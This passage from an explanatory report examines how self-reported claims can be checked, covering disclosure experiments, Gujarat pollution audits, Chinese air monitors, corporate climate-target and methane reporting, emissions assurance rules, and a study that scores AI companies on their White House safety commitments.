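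Two later experiments repeated the game and reported how often senders disclosed each number. Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, recruited 303 people in Nottingham. A third of them played a version close to the original, except that each sender faced two receivers. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, recruited 120 undergraduates in Maryland, half of whom played the one-number game. In both experiments, players kept the same role throughout and didn't find out how they had done in each round.

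| | Farina and Leccese, one number | Montero and Sheth, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who showed a 1 | 6% | 8% |
| Senders who showed a 2 | 29% | 27% |
| Senders who showed a 3 | 73% | 63% |
| Senders who showed a 4 | 92% | 84% |
| Senders who showed a 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Average hidden number | 1.79 | 1.96 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.25 | 2.26 |

Receivers did treat silence as bad news, since a random number would average 3. They just didn't treat it as bad enough.

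Suppose a forecast question asks whether the sender's number is 3 or higher, and the site resolves it as Yes if the sender shows such a number and No otherwise. The reporting rate would be 1 with full unraveling, but it was 0.86 in Maryland and 0.79 in Nottingham. The site would have been wrong in 19% of the silent cases in Maryland and 23% in Nottingham.

Most of those errors would have come from senders who had a 3 and kept quiet. They hurt themselves by doing so, because showing a 3 gets a guess of 3, while silence got about 2.25. Montero and Sheth therefore put part of the blame for incomplete disclosure on the senders. Farina and Leccese cite a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann in which disclosure was incomplete even though the receiver was a computer, which can't be naive. A parcel company with 55% electric vans might hold back that figure because its managers think the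 figure looks mediocre.

People do better if they find out what they missed. When Jin and colleagues gave players feedback, disclosure rose from round to round, and it became nearly complete when players also switched roles at random. Farina and Leccese, who describe this pattern, cite two experiments from around 1990 in which naivety also faded as players learned. But readers of corporate reports rarely get such feedback. They may never learn a figure that a company leaves out, so the game without feedback is probably the closer comparison.

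### Attempts to make receivers more skeptical

Montero and Sheth tried two changes that might have helped receivers. In one version, the two receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing. In the other, the number was presented as a restaurant's hygiene rating, which restaurants in England don't have to display. Neither change made a significant difference. The average guess after silence was 2.23 with the chat and 2.19 with the hygiene ratings, compared with 2.26 in the baseline. Receivers sent messages in only 44% of the rounds, which weakens the test of whether consultation helps. In the restaurant version, senders expected lower guesses after silence but didn't disclose more overall.

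Farina and Leccese gave the other half of their players two secret numbers. The sender could show both, one or neither, and the receiver had to guess each number. Farina and Leccese hoped that seeing one number, such as a 4, next to a blank would make receivers wonder about the blank.

The senders expected that. They predicted that receivers would guess 1.75 on average for a blank next to a visible number, compared with 1.97 when both numbers were hidden. They also showed 33% of their 1s and 2s, up from 17% in the one-number game. But receivers guessed higher for hidden numbers than they had in the one-number game, 2.58 compared with 2.25. The senders had disclosed more to avoid a suspicion that didn't exist, and without feedback they couldn't discover their mistake, though a company that can watch how investors react to its omissions might.

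Readers may also have reasons not to be skeptical. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025), in *Motivated Skepticism*, ran disclosure games in which the hidden information sometimes concerned the receivers' self-image. Compared with neutral games, receivers were less skeptical when a skeptical conclusion threatened that image, but no more skeptical when it flattered them. An investor who has publicly praised a company may have a similar reason to interpret its silence kindly, although Hagenbach and Saucet did not test this.

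These results come from people playing for small sums, on average $19 in Maryland and £13 in Nottingham. Lenders deciding on a large loan may think harder. But the basic game is unusually favorable to disclosure, because showing the number is free and everyone knows that the sender has one.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Regulators can make disclosure compulsory. The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat did this in 1996, when it ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

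The system had safeguards, such as allowing the regulator to decertify auditors who filed false reports and limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the required measurements at a textile plant would have cost an auditor around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking any measurements.

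Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

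- Random assignment. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- A central pool. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a fund raised for the study, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Re-measurement. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck, but not where it would happen.
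- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Duflo and colleagues argue that these parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee, pass some of it to the plant and still make up the readings. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements, even a randomly assigned auditor would be tempted to skip them.

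### False reports and actual emissions

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. This produced two measurements of the same pollutants at the same places and nearly the same time, which is the kind of validation study missing for corporate pledges.

At the plants under the old rules, the colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulate matter from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

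If compliance is the event to be forecast, these figures imply a false-report rate of at least 65%. The rate was higher if auditors misreported any compliant readings. Under the new rules, the gap between auditors and colleges shrank from 29 points to about 5, and the same calculation gives a false-report rate of at least 14%. Duflo and colleagues estimate that false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

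Some misreporting continued. Under the new rules, auditors reported 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant was under the new rules. This difference is unlikely to have arisen simply because the new scheme attracted more honest auditors.

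Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

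The evidence on emissions is weaker than that on reports, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. They believe the extreme readings are real, because those plants had a history of violations.

Over the two years, auditors reported 83% of readings as compliant under the old rules and about 68% under the new ones. A forecaster predicting the audit reports should therefore have given plants under the new rules a lower chance of passing, even though average pollution was falling. Someone who saw only the reports would have thought the new rules made pollution worse.

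The new rules also had no significant effect on whether plants submitted an audit at all. In a typical year, about 30% of the plants in the sample didn't, even though the penalty could be closure. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, the plants that didn't submit included especially dirty ones. Their results on auditors held up when they adjusted for differences between the plants that submitted and those that didn't.

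### Which of the changes mattered?

Every plant under the new rules received the whole package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. In particular, it doesn't show that changing who pays the auditor would be enough on its own.

The evidence on some parts of the new rules is weaker. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. The bonus may explain the jump, but Duflo and colleagues didn't randomize its timing, so another change at the start of that year could also explain it. They also found that auditors whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, apparently because they realized that rechecks could happen there too. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

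Higher fees alone would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues expect that auditors would have kept the extra money or shared it with their clients. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

The best evidence they cite on payment itself comes from credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that payment influences judgments, although nobody assigned the agencies' business at random.

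Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and produced benefits worth $7,300. They describe these figures as far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors. They suggest that auditors may need assignments longer than one year in fields such as financial auditing, where it takes time to learn a client's books.

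### Automatic air monitors in China

The Gujarat trial changed the incentives of the people who did the measuring, whereas China automated the measuring. China's central government had set air pollution targets and given local governments incentives to meet them, and the local governments reported their own progress, as the economist Guojun He discusses in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). To counter suspected tampering, China then introduced automatic monitors on different days in different cities.

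In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) treated the switch to automated monitoring as a natural experiment, a change that researchers didn't arrange but can analyze almost as if they had. They looked for a sudden change in reported pollution on the day of automation, in 654 separate comparisons. There is no particular reason for the air to get dirtier that day, so a jump in the readings points to a change in measurement. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

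If the automatic readings were correct, the earlier ones were about 26% too low. A city with a true level of 135 would have reported 100. A question on whether the city would get below 120 would have resolved Yes, and a forecaster who extrapolated from the official readings would have looked skillful until the monitors arrived.

Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. The link with dirty air fits deliberate tampering, because those cities had more pollution to hide. But some of the 35% jump could come from new equipment that measures differently rather than from earlier dishonesty, and poorer cities may have had worse equipment before.

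After the switch, online searches for face masks and air filters increased. Residents had apparently believed the old readings to some extent and bought too little protection. Like the receivers in the laboratory, they hadn't fully accounted for the interests of the people supplying the information.

### Claims without an agreed instrument

The random assignment in Gujarat and the sharp switching dates in China are good reason to think that control over measurement affects what gets reported. But both studies concern quantities that people know how to measure. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same technology and standardized procedures, so if their readings consistently differed in one direction, the most likely explanation was misreporting. Pay for accuracy also relied on these shared methods, since it rewarded auditors for matching the colleges' readings.

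The same approach would work for counting a parcel company's electric vans, once everyone agreed on what "electric" meant. It would be harder if the company had pledged to take "adequate precautions" against battery fires, because two honest inspectors could visit the same depot and disagree. If their pay depended on matching each other, each would do best to give the verdict they expected from the other, and both might settle on the most conventional answer.

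Random assignment and central payment would still stop the company from choosing a lenient inspector or threatening to fire a strict one. But researchers would have no independent reading for calculating a false-report rate. If the inspectors failed more depots under the new rules, it would be hard to tell whether they had become more accurate or only stricter.

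## What became of companies' climate targets and self-reported emissions

Greenhouse gas emissions are easier to forecast and check than "adequate precautions," because every inspector defines a ton of carbon dioxide the same way. But when a company promises to cut emissions, its own staff typically collect the data and write the report. The figures are part of the company's ESG disclosure, the information it publishes on environmental, social and governance matters, such as emissions, workplace injuries and the makeup of the board.

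Companies divide their emissions into three categories. Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company owns or controls, such as a parcel company's vans. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity and heat that the company buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers. Many companies report these emissions to CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), a nonprofit that surveys companies every year and licenses the data.

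*Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025, compared with 34% in the broader Russell 3000 index.

### The targets for 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), used CDP's data to find out what happened to companies' emissions targets that ended in 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions, which left 1,041 companies. These companies' Scope 1 emissions were about 5% of the world total, and the average target was a 24% cut.

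CDP asks companies each year whether they have an active target and how much of it they have completed. Jiang and colleagues looked at the last thing each company reported about its 2020 target and sorted the companies into three groups:

- Achieved: 633 companies (60.8%). The company had reported 100% progress or marked the target as achieved.
- Failed: 88 companies (8.5%). The company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not completed it.
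- Disappeared: 320 companies (30.7%). The company stopped reporting on an uncompleted target before 2021, but kept answering CDP's survey.

These rules are fairly generous to companies. A company that met its first target and silently dropped its second counts as having achieved its targets. A company that reported success in 2017 and then stopped reporting on the target also counts, even if its emissions rose again by 2020. Companies that left CDP are not in the sample.

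### How many companies succeeded?

The answer depends mostly on what one assumes about the 320 companies whose targets disappeared.

| Treatment of the 320 | Companies that met their targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| Assume that none succeeded | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
| Assume that all succeeded | 953 of 1,041 | 92% |
| Assume that 37% succeeded | about 751 of 1,041 | 72% |

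The 37% comes from a check by Jiang and colleagues of companies that had dropped an absolute target (a fixed limit in tons) but still reported their total emissions for 2020. Of these companies, 63.2% would have missed their target. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, the check covered 117 companies. It left out intensity targets, which limit emissions per unit of output or sales, because the researchers couldn't see the output or sales figures. The 72% therefore depends on the assumption that the rest of the 320 did about as well as those 117.

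If that assumption is roughly right, 84% of the companies that met their targets said so, which is the reporting rate in the model from the first section. A forecasting site that annulled the disappeared cases would have overstated the success rate by about 16 percentage points. One that resolved them as No would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

The distortion is larger in some industries. Of the 28 energy companies in the sample, 15 achieved their targets, 2 failed and 11 stopped reporting on them. Among the 17 that reported an outcome, 88% succeeded, the same as the rate for reported outcomes in the whole sample, but those successes make up only 54% of all 28 energy companies.

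All of these figures depend on the 633 reports of success being true. Jiang and colleagues found that companies in the failed group had cut their emissions less than those in the achieved group. That makes the categories more believable, but the data on cuts also came from the companies' answers to CDP. Nobody measured the emissions independently, so the share of false reports is unknown. If 5% of the success reports were wrong, even the pessimistic figure of 61% would fall to 58%.

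Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise either. Shirley Lu, one of the researchers, told Columbia News Service that their agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. CDP has also removed a search function that let the public see a small number of companies' answers.

### Why companies drop targets

Jiang and colleagues think some of the 320 companies that stopped reporting on their targets quietly abandoned targets they expected to miss, while others replaced theirs with more ambitious ones for later years. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the cases, because only 15% of the companies stopped reporting in 2020.

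The evidence supports both explanations. On average, the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions by about as much as those that reported success, which suggests they hadn't given up. But they were more likely to have been behind the pace that steady progress toward the target would have required in earlier years.

A missed climate target can go unnoticed when a company replaces it with a stricter one. Columbia News Service gives the example of the airline Finnair, which announced in 2017 that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, the company's financial statements didn't mention this target. Finnair had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Anyone who had made a forecast about the original target would still need to know whether Finnair met it.

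Acquisitions cause a different problem. Suppose the parcel company has 1,000 vans, of which 520 are electric, and then buys a rival with 400 vans, of which 40 are electric. Its electric share drops from 52% to 40%, although no van has changed. The company could fairly report either figure, or decide that the old target no longer makes sense. The calculation for the 117 companies has the same weakness. A company could appear to fail because it bought competitors, or to succeed because it sold a factory with high emissions.

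Companies can also change the boundary of what they count. If the parcel company hands half its routes to subcontractors, the emissions from those routes move from Scope 1 to Scope 3. That makes a Scope 1 target easier to meet, even if the same number of diesel vans make the same deliveries. The company might outsource for reasons unrelated to climate, so a question writer would do better to specify the boundary in advance than to judge motives afterward.

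Jiang and colleagues found that climate targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. They suggest that companies there face more pressure to succeed, so quietly dropping a target harms them less than missing it. They also suggest that companies elsewhere may report success less accurately. Failures and disappearances were both less common in countries with greater press freedom.

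### Did anyone notice?

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed to meet their climate targets. In these reports, 26 companies acknowledged the failure, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missed." The other 52 didn't acknowledge it, although they had given CDP the figures that revealed it. A forecasting site that relied on CDP would have resolved all of these cases as No, while one that relied on the sustainability reports would often have found no clear answer.

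Twelve companies issued press releases about how their targets had turned out. All 12 had succeeded, and all received news coverage. In total, the researchers found coverage of 48 successes, 3 failures and no disappearances. The failures were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all admitted them in their sustainability reports. The search started from keywords in headlines, so it would have missed articles that mentioned a target only in the text. Even so, journalists seem to have ignored most outcomes, covering only 8% of the successes and 3% of the failures.

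Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors to whether companies met their targets. They looked at share prices and trading volumes over three days around each of three events: CDP's release of the 2020 data to investors, the publication of a sustainability report by a company that had missed its target, and any news coverage. Companies that missed their targets also saw no significant rise in environmental proposals from shareholders, and no significant fall in media sentiment or environmental ratings, compared with companies that met them. However, the rating firm MSCI did give significantly lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

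The researchers also tested whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, or had excused companies because of ambitious targets or the pandemic. Neither explained the results, but with only 88 failures, the tests could easily have missed a small penalty.

The two companies whose failures made the headlines may have suffered for it. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected from the market's movements, and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies also received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases are too few to rule out other causes, but a manager who saw them might decide it is safer to say nothing.

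Announcing a target brought clearer rewards, as media sentiment and environmental ratings improved significantly afterward, though share prices didn't. The researchers found news coverage of 89 companies' announcements but of only 51 companies' outcomes. The audience that companies wanted to impress therefore rewarded them for setting targets and mostly didn't penalize them for staying silent about the results, so there is little reason to expect the unraveling described earlier.

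### Methane measured from the air

CDP's data can't show whether the outcomes companies reported are correct. Checking them requires independent measurements of emissions. Researchers have taken such measurements most thoroughly for methane from oil and gas sites, where aircraft can detect leaks without the operator's cooperation.

In Colorado, oil and gas companies must submit a yearly inventory of their emissions to the state. Brown, Moy and colleagues (2025), in *Colorado Ongoing Basin Emissions (COBE) Updated Final Report*, compared these inventories with measurements by three aerial survey companies. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the survey companies made 33,085 scans of 10,771 production sites and detected 2,102 emissions. The operators didn't know when the flights would take place.

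A scan captures only a moment and misses small leaks, so the researchers needed a model to estimate a year's emissions. Two teams built one each:

- Colorado State University started from the companies' inventories and added emissions that the aircraft had seen but the inventories probably didn't include. Its estimate was 38,936 metric tons a year, or 1.47 times the 26,415 tons that the companies reported for the same sites.
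- The Colorado School of Mines relied on measurements alone. It estimated 87,210 to 134,352 tons, or 3.3 to 5.1 times the reported figure.

Both teams concluded that the companies had underreported their emissions, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than two. Most of the disagreement seems to be about leaks of less than 5 kilograms an hour, which two of the three survey companies could rarely detect. The Colorado State model assumes that the inventories are about right for normal operations, so its estimate will be too low if the inventories are too low. For small leaks, the Mines team used either published data or continuous monitors at five sites, all in one region and belonging to one company. Brown and colleagues write that it would be "ludicrous" to assume those five sites represent the state. The monitor data produced the highest estimate, so the lower end of the Mines range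 is probably more credible.

Even the aerial study relied partly on the companies it examined. Twelve companies, with about 70% of the sites, volunteered explanations of what the aircraft had detected, and the Colorado State team used these to decide which emissions were already in the inventories. Most of the information in the team's model about each site's equipment also came from the inventories.

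The ratios also depend on which inventory the researchers use. They first compared the flight measurements with the 2022 inventory. Capital & Main's *Colorado's Oil and Gas Industry Is Vastly Underestimating Methane Emissions* gives the ratios from that comparison as about 1.2 and 3.08. In the 2024 inventory, the companies reported about half as much methane as in 2022, although there were 2,871 more wells.

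### Undercounting without dishonesty

Companies can report honestly and still produce a gap this large. They usually estimate methane by counting their equipment and multiplying by a typical emission rate for each piece. The total can be wrong even when the calculation is done correctly, because the rates may be out of date or a valve may be stuck open without anyone knowing. Colorado's inventory also requires companies to list only the equipment with known emissions. Anna Hodshire, who led the Colorado project, told Capital & Main that operators weren't necessarily "trying to get away with something." Most of the emissions found by the most sensitive aircraft were small and within the rules.

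Rutherford, Sherwin and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the methane gap in US oil and natural gas production*, tested this explanation on the national inventory, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiles using similar methods. They kept the basic method but replaced the agency's emission rates with rates based on about 3,700 newer measurements. They estimated 2015 emissions at 6.6 million metric tons of methane, compared with the EPA's 3.6 million. Most of the difference came from storage tanks and leaking equipment. Their total was close to those from studies that measured whole sites, so better data alone could close most of the gap between the inventory and those studies.

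Rare, large leaks are especially easy to miss. *US oil and gas system emissions* combines about a million aerial measurements of sites in six US regions. In 11 of its 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced most of the emissions from well sites. A company that inspects a few typical sites will probably find none of these leaks, so its average will be too low. Large leaks matter less in Colorado, where both teams found that small ones contribute much of the total.

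Comparing aerial measurements with company reports can also exaggerate the gap between them. Aircraft fly during the day, when crews do more maintenance, which releases gas. The Mines team reduced its estimates to allow for this, based on a study which found that extrapolating from daytime readings overstates emissions by about 25%. *Unaddressed uncertainties when scaling regional aircraft emissions surveys to basin emission estimates* (2024) adds that some plumes seen from the air may come from maintenance that companies already report. In one Colorado basin, seven operators recorded 5,910 maintenance events in six weeks.

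In *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) surveyed areas with 70% of US onshore production in 2023. They found about five times as much oil and gas methane as the EPA attributes to those areas, one of the largest published ratios. Part of that gap may come from the EPA putting emissions in the wrong places. The EPA places 79% of onshore oil and gas emissions outside the surveyed areas, where only 30% of production takes place. Its national total, about 7.7 million metric tons, is close to what MacKay and colleagues measured in the surveyed areas alone. The comparison is also with a government inventory, so it can't show how honest any particular company is.

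Most climate targets are percentage cuts, so a company that underreports its emissions by the same ratio every year still reports the correct cut. Suppose a company reports a fall from 100 tons to 64, a cut of 36%. If its true emissions were 1.5 times the reported figure in both years, they fell from 150 to 96, which is also 36%. But if the ratio rose from 1.5 to 2, they fell only from 150 to 128, or 15%. Judging a percentage target therefore requires outside measurements at both the start and the end, and the Colorado flights covered only one period.

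Colorado now makes companies correct for the undercount. They must either build an inventory that includes measurements or multiply their reported emissions by a state factor, which for 2026 is between 2.2 and 2.7 depending on the region, according to Capital & Main. An average correction will be wrong for many individual companies. S&P Global, which sells emissions data, notes that a few operators in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico emit less than they report to the EPA. Colorado's cleaner companies have a reason to pay for their own measurements and avoid the factor. If they do, the companies that still use it will be dirtier than average, like the silent companies in the unraveling model.

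### Assurance and the rules on it

For most companies, whose emissions aren't measured by aircraft, the usual outside check is assurance, which has two levels. In limited assurance, the checker does relatively little testing and says whether anything suggested that the figures were wrong. In reasonable assurance, the checker does more testing and gives a positive opinion that the figures are right, as in a financial audit.

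California is now introducing emissions reporting and assurance through SB 253, a law covering companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. An independent third party must provide the assurance, according to Compliance & Risks' *California's 2026 Climate Reporting*. But the California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, decided not to require even limited assurance in 2026, according to Miller Nash's *CARB Adopts Initial Regulations for SB 253 and SB 261*. The law firm Akin, in its guide *California SB 253*, expects stricter reporting and assurance requirements in 2027. APA Engineering, a compliance vendor, expects the state to require reasonable assurance by 2030.

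Business groups have challenged the law in court. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, a federal appeals court declined to block reporting of Scope 1 and 2 emissions. The court found that the Scope 3 requirement, due to start in 2027, probably violates the right to free speech, and it is now on hold. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports, due the day after the ruling, contain companies' own figures, which no one outside the company is required to check.

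The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires limited assurance of companies' sustainability reports. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to restrict the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual revenue. They also agreed to drop a possible later move to reasonable assurance, a stricter standard.

Studies suggest that assurance makes reported emissions more accurate. *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) found that companies with assurance report a carbon intensity 9.5% higher than their peers, and later reduce it by 3.3%. One explanation is that assurers find emissions that companies had overlooked. If so, an investor who assumes all reports are equally accurate will penalize the companies with the most careful accounts. But companies that buy assurance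 voluntarily may differ from their peers in other ways.

Brandon Gipper of Stanford and his coauthors have stronger evidence that checking itself improves emissions accounting. According to ZEW's *Carbon Accounting Quality*, they found that assurance was associated with better accounting only for the scopes that the assurer checked. If the association arose only because careful companies buy more assurance, one would expect their unchecked figures to be better too. Accounting also improved within companies after three EU countries made assurance of non-financial reports mandatory.

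Assurance still has limits. The company usually chooses and pays the assurer, as factories did under the old rules in Gujarat. An assurer who checks that a company used the right emission rates and added correctly would probably miss a stuck valve at a remote well. Assurance also doesn't help when a company has stopped mentioning its target, but mandatory emissions reporting can. Once a company has to publish its emissions in tons every year, outsiders who know its original absolute target can work out whether the company met it, as Jiang and colleagues did for the 117 companies.

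## Scoring AI companies' pledges from what they publish

AI companies' safety pledges rarely contain a number, unlike climate targets, and outsiders can't see much of the work the pledges describe. Researchers have still scored them, mostly from the companies' own publications.

A score for a company's pledges can measure conduct (what the company did) or disclosure (what it told the public). A company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't publish the results does well on conduct and badly on disclosure. This distinction resembles the one between event-based and confirmation-based questions.

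### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect, but the White House created no way to monitor compliance. Before Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, FedScoop reported that only a handful of the companies were commenting publicly on whether they would keep their commitments.

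Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on evidence available by the end of 2024. They used the wording of the commitments to break them into 30 indicators, and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. They counted only material the companies had deliberately published, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

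Counting the points in a longer version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives these averages:

| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 23% |
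| Reward outsiders for finding flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help users recognize AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publish models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The overall average is 54% in the abstract of the published conference paper and 53.3% in its results section. (The longer version has 53%, and Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract on the conference's website.)

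The published paper also contains two averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The difference equals the three points that the longer version gives Palantir by default because the company doesn't seem to develop frontier models. Without those points, five companies have a combined 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%, and the other 11 have zero.

Default points also explain much of the high average for marking AI-generated content, because companies whose main models don't produce audio or images got full marks. Nvidia received 4 of its 15 points this way. If that commitment were excluded, its score would fall from 50% to 42%, or 11 of 26 points.

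The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership could earn a company two points, because members share information about risks, but that accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The rest could be because members behave better or because they publish more.

A point doesn't always indicate good conduct overall, because Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organizations, although they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

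### A promise kept in silence

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the company's permission. One of the three security indicators is therefore an "insider threat detection program," which watches for employees who might steal or leak the weights.

A company that runs an excellent program but never mentions it gets a zero, the same score as a company that promised a program and never set one up. A third company could get the point by describing a program it has barely put into practice, since the scorers have no way to inspect it.

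Leaving out Palantir, only Anthropic got the point for insider threat detection. Salesforce sells insider threat detection, but Wang and colleagues gave it a zero because it hadn't clearly said that it uses such a program for its own AI systems. Nvidia got a zero for the same reason. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but published no evidence that it had done so.

The average on this indicator is 7% whether all 15 companies run a program or only Anthropic does. A forecaster who wants to know how many of these companies watch for insider theft learns only that at least one says it does.

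The indicator on sharing information with governments has a similar problem. Only non-public information counts, but the evidence of sharing has to be public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because they had public agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

### When silence breaks the promise

Wang and colleagues concede that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised disclosure, and that companies may be keeping the others without saying so. They still consider it fair to score companies on disclosure, because the companies made their pledges publicly, say they support transparency, and can raise their scores by publishing more. Earning the public's trust was also a stated aim of the commitments.

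In the commitment on public reporting, the companies promised to publish, so one that publishes nothing has broken its promise, however much testing it does internally. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, and 15 listed inappropriate uses, but only 5 got the point for reporting safety evaluations. A zero on that point may not mean a broken promise. Microsoft and Nvidia got zeros although they had published safety evaluations, because none covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The pledge exempts results that would be irresponsible to release.

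If a company publishes nothing about a bug bounty, a reward for finding flaws, that is also evidence that it doesn't offer one, because outsiders can't claim a reward they haven't heard of. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and most of them probably had no program that covered AI. Some could have had a secret program, since the AI startup Inflection ran an invitation-only pilot, but a secret program would attract few reports.

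Security is different because a company can protect its weights without telling anyone, and a detailed description of the protections could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to earn the point. The others could probably say as much at little risk, since a thief gains little from learning that a company has an insider threat program. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the 11 companies with zeros lack protections. Some of them also have little to protect, because they mostly don't develop models or, like Meta, release the weights of their main models.

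In the model from the first section, suppose 70% of companies keep a given promise and none falsely claims to. If 95% of the companies with a bug bounty advertise it, a company that doesn't mention one has about a 10% chance of having one. If only 10% of the companies with an insider threat program mention it, a company that doesn't mention one still has a 68% chance of having one. The scoring gives the company a zero in both cases.

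### Asking the companies

Another way to score pledges is to ask the companies what they have done. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, did this in December 2024, when it wrote to the 27 companies that had signed the AI Elections Accord in Munich that February. The accord is a set of eight pledges about deceptive AI content in elections. Twelve companies replied, according to the center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

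The center combined these replies with the results of two earlier requests. In response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, 85% of the companies had provided some information, while fewer than half had posted an update on the accord's website. Even in their replies to Warner, companies addressed only 75% of their commitments on average.

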